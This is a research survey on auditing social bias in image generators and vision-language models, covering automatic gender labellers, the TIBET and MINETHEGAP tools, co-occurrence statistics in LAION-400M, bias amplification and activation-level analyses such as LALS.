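| MiVOLO | +0.93% | −1.92% | −2.85% | 98.9% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 81.4% |
| FairFace | +1.46% | −0.55% | −5.55% | 98.4% | 71.6% | 98.7% | 88.3% |
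| CLIP-Enhance | +0.53% | −1.23% | −0.47% | 97.5% | 82.9% | 99.0% | 92.4% |

CLIP-Prob has the best accuracy but the worst bias scores. It ignores any image for which CLIP's confidence in the gender is below 90%, which also removes 80.9% of the clear images and leaves only three or four per prompt on average. With four images, the coin-toss generator would score 0.38 instead of 0.18, so the small number of images may account for a large part of the overestimate. This would also explain why the error was largest for Dreamlike, whose pictures were the most balanced. CLIP-Prob wrongly ranked it as more biased than SD3.

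Lyu and colleagues took CLIP-Prob from Seshadri and colleagues, so the percentages for engineers above depend on this kind of filter. Seshadri and colleagues applied the filter to both the training images and the generated ones, and compared percentages of women instead of absolute differences, so the error doesn't apply directly to their results. But the filter may remove more images of one gender than the other.

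An overall score can also be accurate because errors on individual prompts cancel out. MiVOLO's overall score for SDXL was within 1% of the truth, but its result for a typical prompt was off by 0.158 on a scale from −1 (only women) to 1 (only men), compared with 0.092 for FairFace. FairFace is therefore the better choice for an auditor who wants to know about nurses, even though MiVOLO's overall score was closer.

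CLIP-Enhance uses a face detector to remove images without a clear face, then removes those in which the second-largest person takes up more than half the area of the largest. It crops each remaining image to one person and uses CLIP to label the gender. Its scores differed from the human scores by 0.47% to 1.23%, and it had the smallest errors for individual prompts. Lyu and colleagues designed it after studying the other detectors' failures on these 6,000 images and tested it on the same images, so it may do somewhat worse on images from a new generator.

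Gupta and Brown's audit labelled images using DeepFace, with a setting that returns a label even if it finds no face. They report a face in every image, although Lyu and colleagues found many unclear pictures from two of the same models. One author checked 50 of the labels and agreed with 48, which is compatible with a true accuracy from about 86% to 99%. Gupta and Brown are probably right that SDXL draws more men than SD3 (81.0% against 70.1%), though the size of the gap is less certain. Among the clear images that people labelled for Lyu and colleagues, 84% of SDXL's and 78% of SD3's showed men.

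Gender is one of the easier attributes to label. *BiasIG* (2026) compared five models' labels with human labels on 1,000 generated images. The models matched the human labels for gender 87–100% of the time, but for age only 32–82%. Further training on face photographs raised the best model's accuracy on age from 82% to 95%.

### Tools that propose what to check

A list of prompts and attributes finds only what its author thought of. Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues (2023), in *TIBET*, used a language model to suggest what might be skewed in the pictures for a given prompt. The tool works in five steps:

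1. GPT-3.5 reads the prompt and names possible axes of bias, such as gender, culture or facial expression.
2. For each axis it writes alternative versions of the prompt, called counterfactuals.
3. The image generator draws 48 pictures for the original prompt and 48 for each counterfactual.
4. MiniGPT-v2, a model that answers questions about images, describes every picture, and the tool counts the concepts in its answers.
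5. The tool compares the counts for the original prompt with those for each counterfactual.

The comparison gives a Concept Association Score (CAS). If concept c appears w_c times for the original prompt and w′_c times for the counterfactual,

CAS = Σ_c min(w_c, w′_c) / Σ_c max(w_c, w′_c)

Suppose an auditor generates 48 pictures from the prompt "a duck", and MiniGPT-v2 detects water in 40 of them and grass in the other 8. With the counterfactual prompt "a duck on a lake", it detects water in all 48 pictures, and with "a duck in a field", it detects grass in all 48. The CAS between the default pictures and the lake pictures is 40/56, or 0.71, compared with 8/88, or 0.09, for the field pictures, so the generator's default duck is much more like a duck on a lake than a duck in a field.

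A second score, the mean absolute deviation (MAD), summarises the axis. It is the average distance of the CAS values from their mean, divided by the largest average distance possible for that number of counterfactuals. For the duck, the MAD is 0.62. If half of the original pictures had shown water and half grass, both CAS values would be 0.33 and the MAD would be 0.

The MAD depends heavily on the counterfactuals. If every duck stood on a pavement, neither the lake nor the field would match, so both CAS values and the MAD would be 0. The tool would report no bias even though all the pictures had the same setting.

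Chinchure and colleagues asked people which axes were relevant to 100 prompts. People agreed with 90% of the axes GPT-3.5 proposed, but it proposed only 54% of those they considered relevant. It proposed 87% of the relevant social biases, but fewer of the incidental links, such as the one between programmers and glasses. The MAD had a rank correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings of how biased the pictures were. *BAFIS* (Klassert, Ulges and Fu, 2026) also found only partial agreement between established metrics and users' ratings.

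TIBET still needs a person to supply the prompt. *MINETHEGAP* (Cohen, Spingarn and colleagues, 2025) automates that step with a genetic algorithm. A language model writes a set of prompts, the program keeps those that produce the most biased pictures, and the language model changes them (from "a doctor" to "a dentist", for example) and adds new ones for the next round. To score a prompt, the program uses CLIP embeddings to compare its pictures with a range of written variations of the prompt, and looks for variations that no picture matches. For "a photo of a nurse", the comparison showed that Stable Diffusion 2.1 mostly drew greyscale pictures and that FLUX.1 Schnell often added a mask. Because the search looks for extreme cases, its results don't show how often ordinary prompts produce biased pictures.

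### Errors that don't average out

TIBET's scores rely on MiniGPT-v2's answers, which had an error rate of 18% in a user study. To estimate how such errors affect the scores, Chinchure and colleagues inserted simulated errors into the answers for 30 prompts and averaged the results over ten runs. At an error rate of 18%, the CAS changed by only 4.73% and the MAD by 13.11%.

The simulation assumes that errors are independent, so a mistake on one picture doesn't change the chance of a mistake on the next. Suppose a generator draws 24 male and 24 female programmers. If the labeller has an 18% chance of getting each picture wrong, it will label about four men as women and about four women as men, and the totals will stay close to 24 each. But if it only mistakes women for men, the same overall error rate gives about 33 men and 15 women. With correctly labelled counterfactuals for male and female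 programmers, the MAD would rise from 0 to 0.34. Drawing more pictures would reduce the random error but not this systematic one.

In practice, labelling errors tend to favour one label over another. All of the detectors that Lyu and colleagues tested were better at recognising men than women. Face++ misclassified 23% of the women as men. At that rate, it would label four or five of 20 female nurses as men. Audits of objects can have the same problem. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), an audit of generated objects such as cars, backpacks and cups, found that its labeller sometimes reported the material of the table instead of the product's. If a generator usually puts its cups on wooden tables, an audit could report a false link between cups and wood.

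Automatic labels can agree closely with human labels overall and still contain errors that lean in one direction. In *ContextBias* (2026), the automatic labels agreed with the human consensus almost as well as the annotators agreed with one another (a kappa of 0.82, compared with 0.91), but the remaining disagreements could still all lean the same way. The error rate can also depend on which model generated the images. *Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) used Gemini 3.5 Flash as an automatic judge of bias and found that it matched human labels 92.7% of the time for images from open models, but only 69.5% for images from proprietary ones. Comparing the two groups with that judge would partly measure the judge's errors, so the study relied on human labels.

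An audit from October 2026 shows how such errors can produce a false trend. *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias* (Alvero, Dennison and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 generators with prompts that never mentioned looks, and compared the faces with photographs of real people. The gap between generated and real faces appeared to be closing on three automatic measures of attractiveness. It fell from 0.88 to 0.36 standard deviations between versions 6 and 8 of Midjourney, and three recent commercial systems showed no gap or a negative one.

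Alvero and colleagues also had 550 people rate the attractiveness of a sample of the faces from 1 to 7. The raters found faces from all 23 generators with enough images more attractive than the photographs, including those from the three systems that had seemed to have no gap. For Midjourney, the gap grew from 0.97 points in version 6 to 1.62 in version 8. With only the automatic measures, the researchers would have reported an improvement that people didn't see.

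## How much of a model's association comes from its training data?

When an image generator draws nearly every nurse as a woman, it may just be reproducing an imbalance in its training data. To find out, auditors count how often two concepts co-occur in that data and compare the counts with the model's behaviour. Ghate and colleagues found that the family of the training dataset predicted CLIP's embedding scores better than the model's size or architecture did, but their regression couldn't show which properties of a dataset matter. Counting requires access to the data, so most of this work uses LAION, a family of public collections of image–caption pairs from the web.

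### Counting words in captions

The cheapest audit counts only the words in captions. Common words appear together often just by chance, so researchers usually correct for this with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(a, b) = log [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a) is the share of captions that contain word a, and p(a, b) is the share that contain both words. If 1% of captions contain "lemon" and 5% contain "yellow", both words would appear in 0.05% of captions if they occurred independently. If both appear in 0.2%, the ratio is 4 and the PMI is about 1.39.

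In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) computed PMI for pairs drawn from 21,718 words in the captions of LAION-400M. They generated 200,000 pictures, each combining a familiar object with a second thing, and tested whether a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M could name the familiar object. Accuracy rose with the PMI of the pair (r = 0.97) and was 14 percentage points higher for the top 5% of pairs than for the bottom 5%. So CLIP recognises a broom, for example, less reliably beside something unusual. The correlation must be between averages for groups of pictures, since a single answer is either right or wrong. Part of the effect may arise because the image generator draws rare combinations badly, but a similar pattern appeared when Qu and Xie pasted small pictures of the second object onto real photographs (r =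 0.75, with a gap of 10 points).

Captions are a poor guide to gender because people tend to mention what is surprising and leave out what is obvious. Few people who post a photo of a lemon write that it is yellow. In a sample of LAION images of mechanics, Seshadri and colleagues found that 68% of the captions for women stated the person's gender, compared with 30% for men. Suppose 100 photos show 80 male and 20 female mechanics. At those rates, the captions identify 24 men and about 14 women, so an auditor who relies only on the captions will report 36% women instead of 20%. To avoid this error, an audit has to label the images too.

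### Labelling the people in LAION-400M

Girrbach and colleagues did this for the whole of LAION-400M. Their copy contains 376 million image–caption pairs, because the dataset consists of links and some no longer work. They used an object detector, YOLO11, to draw a box around every person, then discarded boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels because automatic gender labels become unreliable below that size. This left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. A human annotator checked the boxes in 200 images and found no mistakes in 82.5% of the images. In another 10%, the detector had drawn a box around something that wasn't a person, and in 7.5% it had missed someone.

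Three chat models labelled perceived gender in a sample of 3 million boxes as "male", "female", "mixed" or "unclear". The researchers chose 100,000 boxes on which the models agreed (with a looser rule for "mixed") and used most of them to train a classifier based on SigLIP, which then labelled the full dataset. The classifier was right for 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing, but this overstates its accuracy on the full dataset because those boxes also came from the cases on which the models agreed. On two datasets with human labels, its accuracy was 95% and 90%, and the researchers attribute the lower figure partly to errors in the human labels.

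Race and ethnicity were harder to label. For each of seven groups, Girrbach and colleagues searched the captions for country names and related terms, and kept a box only if all three chat models chose the group that the caption suggested. All three chose the caption's group for 33.5% of the "Black" candidates but only 2.7% of the "Latino" ones. A classifier trained on the boxes they kept was about 87% accurate.

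Two people then labelled 648 images by hand. For race and ethnicity, Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement, averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a person and was 0.654 between the two people. The classifier agrees with a person almost as well as another person does. But people often disagree, especially about who looks White, Latino or Middle Eastern, so the counts for these groups are uncertain however good the classifier is.

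The classifier never confused men with women in this check, but it sometimes assigned a gender, apparently from clothing, to people so hidden that the annotators chose "unclear". Such labels can add the classifier's own associations to the counts, as CLIP's labels for inverted images can.

### Crime words and other associations in the data

Men appear in about 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. White people appear in about 28%, roughly four times as many as Black people, the next largest group. More than half of the boxes have no clear racial or ethnic label.

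Girrbach and colleagues also collected the images whose captions contain any of 63 crime words, such as "thief", "fraud" and "suspect". They compared each group's share of these images with its usual share in the dataset:

| Group | Relative change in share |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
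| East Asian | −22% |

An increase of 206% means about three times the usual share, so a group that normally makes up 2% of the images would make up about 6% of the images with crime words in their captions. The person pictured may not be a criminal, since a caption with "arrest" or "corruption" may accompany a photograph of a police officer, a lawyer or a politician. CLIP could still learn to link that person's appearance with crime, because it is trained to match the image with the whole caption. In both the dataset and a CLIP model trained on it, almost every crime word was associated more with men.

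Captions were also negative more often for images of men (33%) than for images of women (21%), and 40% of the captions for images of Middle Eastern people were negative. But a hate-speech detector gave higher scores to the captions for images of women. Many of the high scores came from sexual content, so a lower share of negative captions doesn't mean the captions are respectful.

To look for associations beyond a fixed word list, the researchers had a chat model describe each person and used sparse autoencoders to find topics in the descriptions. Middle Eastern men had a high PMI with firearms and the military, and White women with pregnancy and flowers. Some results were plainly accidental, such as the programming language Java scoring highly for Southeast Asian people because the method confused it with the island. The chat model's own associations may also have influenced its descriptions.

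### Comparing the dataset with the models

The transfer test compares a word's gender balance in LAION-400M with its gender association in trained models. Girrbach and colleagues used two lists of social categories, such as "sailor" and "homeowner", and kept the words that appear in at least 100 captions. This left 2,261 categories from one list and 356 from So-B-IT, the word list by Hamidieh and colleagues.

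For each category c, the dataset score is the share of women among images whose caption contains c and whose people are all of one perceived gender. The CLIP score compares the text embedding of c with a set F of images of women and a set M of images of men, and is positive when the embedding is closer to the images of women. It has the same form as the single-image score in *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, but applies to a word instead of an image. For Stable Diffusion 1.1 and 1.4, the score is the share of women in 100 generated pictures that each show exactly one person of clear gender. The researchers generated up to 500 pictures per category to get enough that qualified.

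They then fitted a straight line to predict the model's score from the dataset's score. For a CLIP model and the larger word list, R² was 0.71 when F and M came from LAION-400M itself, and 0.57 and 0.64 when they came from two other image collections. Twelve CLIP models showed the same pattern. The fit was weaker for So-B-IT, probably because its adjectives often describe things other than people. For the two versions of Stable Diffusion, R² was 0.64 and 0.63. The results for race were inconclusive because too few captions link the categories to people who aren't White.

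### What the 60–70% figure means

Girrbach and colleagues' headline result, that a linear fit predicts 60–70% of gender bias, refers to R²:

R² = 1 − Σ_c (y_c − ŷ_c)² / Σ_c (y_c − ȳ)²

Here y_c is the model's score for category c, ŷ_c is the line's prediction, and ȳ is the average score. R² is the share of the variation between categories that the line accounts for, so the 60–70% figure is not the share of CLIP's association between "nurse" and "woman" that comes from the training data.

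Suppose women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of the training images for three jobs. One generator draws 5%, 35% and 65% women, and another draws 5%, 50% and 95%. A straight line fits each generator's results perfectly, so R² is 1 for both. But the first generator draws 15 points fewer women in every job, and the second exaggerates the imbalances. To detect these differences, an auditor needs the line's slope and intercept as well as R². Something like the first pattern occurs in the real results. Categories with about as many women as men in the data tend to lean male in CLIP, and Stable Diffusion still produced mostly men for many categories with mostly women in the data.

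Predictions can also be poor among similar words even when R² is high across thousands of categories. For example, counts can help separate "nurse" from "plumber" but be of little use for separating "burglar" from "thief". When Girrbach and colleagues looked only at 59 crime words or 42 personality traits, the correlation was positive but low.

The test doesn't show that the counted images caused the associations, since the researchers didn't retrain any model. Both versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on subsets of LAION-5B, a different and larger collection, and Seshadri and colleagues note that the models' text encoder came from OpenAI, which hasn't published its training data. The counts from LAION-400M still predicted the models' pictures well, which suggests that the counts partly reflect the web in general. A useful control would be to repeat the test with a model trained on unrelated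 data. If R² barely fell, the test would be weak evidence about the influence of any particular dataset.

Shared errors may raise R² too. The gender labels come from a version of SigLIP, so if SigLIP and CLIP both associate scrubs with women, the dataset score and the CLIP score for "nurse" will agree partly for that reason. The highest R² came from images the researchers had collected to train their gender classifier. They attribute the better fit to these images' similarity to CLIP's training data, which is plausible, but the classifier could also have contributed.

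### Explaining the rest

Some of the remaining 30–40% is measurement error. With 100 generated pictures, a share near 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points. If the shares for different categories have a standard deviation of 25 points, this noise makes up only 4% of the variance. The error is larger for rare words, because a word that appears in just 100 captions may have only a few dozen usable images. Words with several meanings also add error. Seshadri and colleagues found that training captions with "president" often referred to presidents of companies or clubs, while Stable Diffusion drew heads of state.

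Replacing the straight line with a cubic polynomial raised R² by only one to three points, so Girrbach and colleagues expect counting indirect co-occurrences to improve the fit more. *CLIP the Bias* (Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of pilots. Even if a dataset shows equal numbers of male and female pilots, CLIP may associate "pilot" with men because cockpits look like machines and machines appear with men elsewhere in the data. A count of captions with "pilot" would miss this indirect link.

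### The bias amplification paradox

A model trained to reproduce its data should draw about as many female engineers as the data contain, but generators often seem to exaggerate the imbalance. Seshadri and colleagues investigated why, using Stable Diffusion, 62 occupations and four prompts such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They generated 500 pictures for each occupation and prompt, and sampled 500 training images for each occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training images, amplification is

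A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

For engineers, G was 10% and T was 25%, so A is 40 − 25, or 15 points. This gap disappears when the comparison is limited to captions without gender words. Captions with gender words raise T because 40% of the engineers they describe are women. Captions mention gender more often when the person's gender goes against the stereotype.

Captions also include details that prompts lack, such as clothes, activities and places. To reduce this difference, the researchers selected the 500 captions most similar to each prompt. Finally, they used the training captions as prompts. The table gives the average amplification for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

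| Comparison | Amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| All captions that contain the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Captions most similar to the prompt | 6.76 |
| Similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Training captions without gender words used as prompts | 2.05 |

Matching the captions to the prompts removes about two thirds of the apparent amplification, and using captions as prompts removes nearly all of it. The 0.68 is partly to be expected, because 59.5% of the captions state a gender and the model almost always follows it, so the 2.05 is more informative. The amplification that remains after matching depends on the prompt. It was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of".

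The averages leave out occupations that lean towards women in the training data and men in the pictures, or the reverse. A job that went from 55% women in the training data to 20% in the pictures wouldn't count, so the method could miss a general shift towards men. People who type short prompts will still get 10% women among engineers, whatever the explanation. The uncorrected comparison is also still in use, and a 2026 survey by Smith and colleagues cites the 10% and 25% for engineers as an example of amplification.

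The paradox also affects the transfer test, which includes captions with gender words. If these captions move most categories closer to an even balance, they make the generator look more extreme than its data. Girrbach and colleagues think Stable Diffusion pushes moderate imbalances towards 0% or 100%. The difference between captions and prompts may explain part of this effect.

### Associations that counts can't capture

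Some amplification arises only when the model generates a picture. Most diffusion models use guidance, which makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it at each step, then exaggerates the difference. Users can set the strength of guidance. In *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that the share of women in FLUX.2's pictures of a typical occupation varied by 15.9 percentage points between guidance strengths, with no change to the training data or the weights.

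A simplified version of their argument treats gender as the only thing that guidance responds to. If p(g) is the share of gender g without a prompt and p(g | prompt) the share with one, then guidance gives

p_w(g | prompt) ∝ p(g) × [p(g | prompt) / p(g)]^w

When the guidance weight w is 1, guidance leaves the prompt's own share unchanged. Suppose that 60% of the people drawn without a prompt are women, and that the prompt "a journalist" by itself gives 50%. With w = 4, the share of women falls to 23%, because guidance exaggerates the difference between the 50% and the 60%. The share would stay the same only for a job whose prompt by itself gives exactly 60% women.

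In the real models, guidance left the share of women unchanged when it was about 61% for Stable Diffusion 3 and 63% for FLUX.2. This helps explain why generators exaggerate male majorities more than female ones. In FLUX.2, stronger guidance increased the majority in 96.2% of the prompts for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, but in only 39.6% of those for jobs that mostly women do. The difference shrank when Kim and colleagues adjusted the model's prediction without a prompt to be less female.

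Besides guidance, an auditor can also change how a diffusion model removes noise. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can strengthen or weaken an association while the trained model stays the same. Comparisons between generated pictures and training data are hard to interpret unless the auditor reports these settings.

Chat models go through further training after they learn from their main dataset. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, 2026) had OLMo 3, a text-only language model, write stories about people with a given occupation and education. When the profile left gender open, each later training stage made the model more likely to write the person as a woman. Counts from image–caption pairs would not reflect this change in a vision-language model built on such a language model.

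### Retraining on balanced data

The most direct way to test whether co-occurrence causes an association is to change the data and retrain the model. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues trained more than 150 CLIP models, each on a billion image–text pairs. Some models used the original data, while others used a version with equal numbers of men and women and no correlation between gender and occupation. The researchers measured the associations by comparing how strongly CLIP matched each occupation with pictures of men and with pictures of women.

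Balancing the data reduced this difference, which is much stronger evidence of cause than a correlation across categories. But balancing also removed about 10% of the examples and changed the mix of pictures with and without people, which may have contributed to the reduction. The researchers also conclude that balanced data are not enough to guarantee fair behaviour in applications.

The researchers also tried to remove indirect links by breaking the correlation between gender and objects such as computers and briefcases. This made CLIP less likely to favour "man" or "woman" for unrelated pictures, but it reduced the improvement for occupations. They think the extra requirements conflicted with the original ones, so the procedure could no longer satisfy them all. The result therefore doesn't establish how much indirect co-occurrence matters.

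The order of the data also mattered in models that switched between original and balanced data during training. CLIP's general preference for "man" or "woman" depended mostly on the data used last, even if that was only the final 10% of training. Its links between gender and occupation depended on how long it had trained on balanced data, whether that came first or last. Two models trained on the same pairs in a different order can therefore end up with different general preferences, which counts over the whole dataset can't predict.

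Smaller experiments with objects show that it is hard to remove a co-occurrence without side effects. Qu and Xie trained CLIP further on photographs with unrelated objects pasted into them. The accuracy gap between common and rare pairs fell from 10 points to 1 on new pictures made in the same way, but the extra training barely helped on fully generated pictures. In 2026, *Personalized Generative Models for Contextual Debiasing* used generated images to separate objects from their usual surroundings. People appeared less often with handbags and snowboards in the new data, but dining tables appeared more often with wine glasses, possibly because the image generator had associations of its own.

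## Do a model's activations, answers and drawings agree?

An auditor can also get different results from a single model depending on whether they measure its activations, its answers or, if it is a unified multimodal model, its drawings. Researchers who compared these within single models found that they often disagree, so an auditor who measures only the easiest one could miss a link between "nurse" and "woman" that appears in another.

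### How LALS reads gender from activations

Marin-Llobet and colleagues compared activations with answers in four chat models of seven or eight billion parameters: Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, LLaVA-v1.6 and InternVL2.5. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash generated more than 800 pictures of faceless or obscured workers in 15 occupations, and a human annotator discarded any with visible signs of gender. To read the activations, the team introduced the Latent Association Leaning Score (LALS), which takes four steps:

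1. The model's text encoder embeds a list of female words, such as "mother" and "actress", and an equally long list of male words. Each female entry i gets the label g_i = +1 and each male entry gets −1.
2. LatentLens, the method of Krojer and colleagues, converts the activation of one visual token at one layer into a vector that is comparable with those entries.
3. The score for token t at layer ℓ is the average label of its k nearest entries by cosine similarity, with k = 20: LALS(t, ℓ) = (1/k) Σ g_i.
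4. The score for the whole picture is the average over the 5% of tokens whose scores are furthest from zero.

Positive scores indicate a female association and negative scores a male one. If 14 of a token's 20 nearest entries are female and 6 are male, the token scores (14 − 6)/20, or 0.4. In a picture with 400 visual tokens, the last step keeps 20. If 12 of these score 0.5 and 8 score −0.5, the picture's score is their average, 0.1.

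The team chose 5% because it worked best on pictures of people with visible gender, though values from 3% to 15% gave similar results. The other 95% of the picture doesn't affect the score, so a few patches of clothing can determine it.

### Female activations, male answers

As with nurses, the two Qwen models and InternVL almost never mentioned a gender when they described people in the other occupations. LLaVA sometimes did, and usually said male, as it did for 80% of the delivery drivers. The team then asked the models, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" and required a one-word answer. The table shows how often each model answered "female" for nine of the occupations, and whether the activations in the middle of the network leaned toward female or male.

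| Occupation | Women in US workforce | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL | Activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | Male |
| Pilot | 7.0% | 37% | 42% | 12% | 12% | Male |
| Florist | 66.0% | 15% | 17% | 12% | 18% | Female |
| Maid or cleaner | 86.4% | 2% | 2% | 2% | 2% | Male |
| Nurse | 87.3% | 67% | 65% | 42% | 53% | Female |
| Hairdresser | 92.0% | 12% | 12% | 3% | 8% | Female |
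| Babysitter | 93.2% | 28% | 28% | 3% | 17% | Female |
| Preschool teacher | 97.1% | 60% | 53% | 27% | 47% | Female |
| Makeup artist | 98.0% | 88% | 80% | 60% | 88% | Female |

The models answered "male" for 88–97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Makeup artists were the only occupation for which all four models mostly answered "female". No occupation had male-leaning activations and mostly female answers.

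The scores also changed from layer to layer. For firefighters, they leaned male from the start, and more strongly in later layers. For nurses and makeup artists, they leaned increasingly female until about 70–80% of the way through the network, then less so, but stayed female. For florists, hairdressers and preschool teachers, they leaned female in the middle layers but much less so by the last layer, where they sometimes leaned male. Marin-Llobet and colleagues conclude that the late layers filter out female signals and let male ones through.

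Some of the male answers could be due to the pictures, if Gemini gave its faceless hairdressers male-looking bodies and the annotator missed this. That is less likely because Balestri's audit found that Google's image generator drew mostly women when the prompt left gender open. Comparing the answers with people's guesses about gender in the same pictures would settle the question.

### What LALS responds to

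Several checks suggest that LALS responds to gender. In pictures of a kitchen and a building site, it stayed near zero without people and moved in the expected direction when the scene contained a man or a woman. It averaged 0.001 across ten pictures without people. Shuffling the gender labels of the reference words shrank the signal by 98%, but this is weaker evidence than it looks, because random labels tend to cancel out whatever the words measure.

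The team also trained a linear probe on 200 pictures of people whose gender was visible. The probe was 97% accurate at layer 4, and its estimates on ambiguous pictures had a correlation of 0.52 with LALS (p = 0.003). That correlation and p-value imply about 30 data points, and the two measures share only about a quarter of their variance. The researchers expected a moderate correlation because the probe learned from obvious cues that the ambiguous pictures lack.

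Pink scrubs more than doubled nurses' female score compared with blue scrubs, and a pink hat roughly halved construction workers' male score. A female score could therefore mean that the model represents the person as a woman, or only that the picture contains things that usually appear with women. Pictures of florists' shops and hair salons with nobody in them would help to tell these two explanations apart.

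The curves don't seem to be specific to generated pictures. Layer-by-layer scores from ten real photographs per group correlated with those from generated pictures at 0.90 for construction workers and 0.64 for nurses. The correlation for nurses wasn't significant (p = 0.122). That p-value fits a comparison of seven layers, so the test had little power regardless of how many photographs were averaged.

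### Do the late layers suppress anything?

A simpler change, an equal shift in every score, could produce the same three patterns. Suppose firefighters, florists and nurses score −0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 in the middle of the network, and every score then drops by 0.35. The new scores are −0.65, −0.05 and 0.25. The male signal seems to grow, the florists' score crosses zero, and the nurses' score shrinks but stays female, even though no process treats the two genders differently.

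Such a shift could come from the projection in the second step of LALS. Marin-Llobet and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested how much their scores and curves depend on it. The choice of lens can matter a great deal. In models built on Qwen2, Krojer and colleagues found that fewer than 20% of visual tokens were interpretable with a simpler method called EmbeddingLens, while consistently more were interpretable with LatentLens.

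The visual tokens in the late layers may also have no effect on the answer. A chat model computes its answer at the end of the text, a position that takes in information from the visual tokens layer by layer. If it has already taken in the gender information by the middle of the network, later changes in the visual tokens won't affect the answer. Pictures of visibly female people would be a good test, because the models label them correctly. If the scores for these pictures fell just as much in the late layers, the fall couldn't explain why the models answer "male".

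Instruction tuning isn't the only cause of the decline, because the version of Qwen2-VL without it had similar curves, with a milder drop at the end. When the input was only an occupation name, without a picture, the female signal instead grew in the late layers for "nurse", "librarian" and "florist". This result supports the claim that the drop is specific to visual tokens. Marin-Llobet and colleagues infer more broadly that the associations originate in the vision encoder, but the result also suggests that the language model links these jobs with women on its own.

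### Changing the signal

The team ran two interventions to test whether the middle-layer signal affects the answers. In the first, they built a gender direction from the text embeddings and removed it from all visual tokens at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL, using 20 pictures per occupation. The share of "female" answers fell from 65% to 30% for nurses, from 60% to 40% for preschool teachers and from 50% to 40% for librarians. It stayed at 0% for firefighters.

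The result for pilots is harder to explain. The model's activations for pictures of pilots didn't lean female, yet removing the direction lowered the share of "female" answers from 45% to 30%. That is a change of three pictures, so it may be chance. It could also mean that any damage to the visual tokens makes the model default to "male". Removing a random direction would have tested this second explanation, but the team used a random control only in the other intervention.

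There they added a female direction, computed from pictures of visibly female and visibly male people. They did this for three occupations whose activations leaned female but whose answers were mostly male. In Qwen2-VL, the share of "female" answers rose from about 22% to 100% as the added vector grew. In LLaVA, it reached about 97% before the output degraded. A random vector of the same size barely changed the answers. Adding the female direction in late layers had no effect, but activations are several times larger there, so the same vector changes them relatively little.

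Together, the interventions make it likely that the middle-layer signal contributes to the answers. They also show that a strong enough female signal gets through the late layers. So the activations and answers disagree partly because the signal is too weak. A florist's picture produces some female signal, but not enough to make the model answer "female".

### A preference for the word "male"

The forced choice may add its own bias. Suppose a picture favours "female" by two to one, but the model is biased towards the word "male" by four to one whatever the picture shows. The combined odds are two to one for "male", so a model that always gives its most probable answer will answer "male" every time. The activations would then lean female and the answers male, even though the model had not suppressed anything.

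Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked the forced-choice question without an image to measure this kind of prior, but their paper doesn't report the answers. In their other results, Qwen2-VL answered "female" for 0% of firefighters and 88% of makeup artists. A preference for "male" alone would produce about the same answers for every occupation, but a fixed preference combined with evidence from the picture fits these results well.

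When the team asked Qwen2-VL to list visual cues before guessing, it wrote that a flower shop is typically associated with women, added that the job isn't gender-specific, and answered "male". This fits the same explanation, since the model listed evidence for "female" but still answered "male". The question also puts "male" before "female". Reversing the order, or having the model answer "A" or "B", would show how much of the male default depends on the answer words and their order.

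None of this affects a search engine that uses the activations directly. In a small retrieval test, 70–80% of the nearest neighbours of ambiguous pictures of florists and preschool teachers were pictures of women, compared with almost none for construction workers. The team calls this result preliminary because its reference pictures showed women indoors and men outdoors, so the search may have matched the setting rather than the gender.

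### Answers and drawings in unified models

Drawing raises the same problem, since a picture of a nurse usually has to show somebody. In *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested six unified models with 50 occupation prompts and 160 images per prompt. The gender bias score was the absolute difference between the shares of men and women, as labelled by a classifier. The unified models scored from 0.83 (Emu3) to 0.90 (Janus-Pro), compared with 0.67 for Stable Diffusion. Janus scored 0.87, which corresponds to a split of about 93.5% to 6.5% for a typical occupation. Because the score is an absolute difference, it doesn't show which gender was in the majority.

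To measure bias in answers, Liu and colleagues gave each model an empty image and asked for the gender of a person in a given occupation, such as a nurse, with "male", "female" and "unknown" as options. They collected 100 answers per occupation and applied the same measure. Most models showed a pronounced bias. Janus often did not choose a gender. Liu and colleagues call this combination of cautious answers and skewed drawings "partial alignment". In their abstract, they write that bias in understanding appears minimal in such cases, but in their discussion they call it moderate for Janus.

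The "unknown" option may explain much of the difference. Suppose a model answers "unknown" 90 times, "male" nine times and "female" once. If all 100 answers count, the bias score is 0.08. If only the ten answers that name a gender count, it is 0.80, which is close to the scores for drawings. The low score is due more to the many "unknown" answers than to an even split between genders. A forced choice without "unknown" would be a fairer comparison with drawing, and in the chat models above, forced choices revealed strong defaults behind neutral descriptions.

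Liu and colleagues looked for the source of the bias in VILA-U, whose language model produces a sequence of image tokens that a decoder turns into a picture. A linear probe accurately predicted gender from the vision encoder's embeddings. Prompts that named a group reliably produced pictures of that group, so the decoder seems to render the tokens it receives faithfully. The image tokens for neutral prompts were closest to those for prompts that named whichever gender or race the model mostly drew. If "firefighter" produces nearly the same tokens as "male firefighter", the skew exists before the decoder starts.

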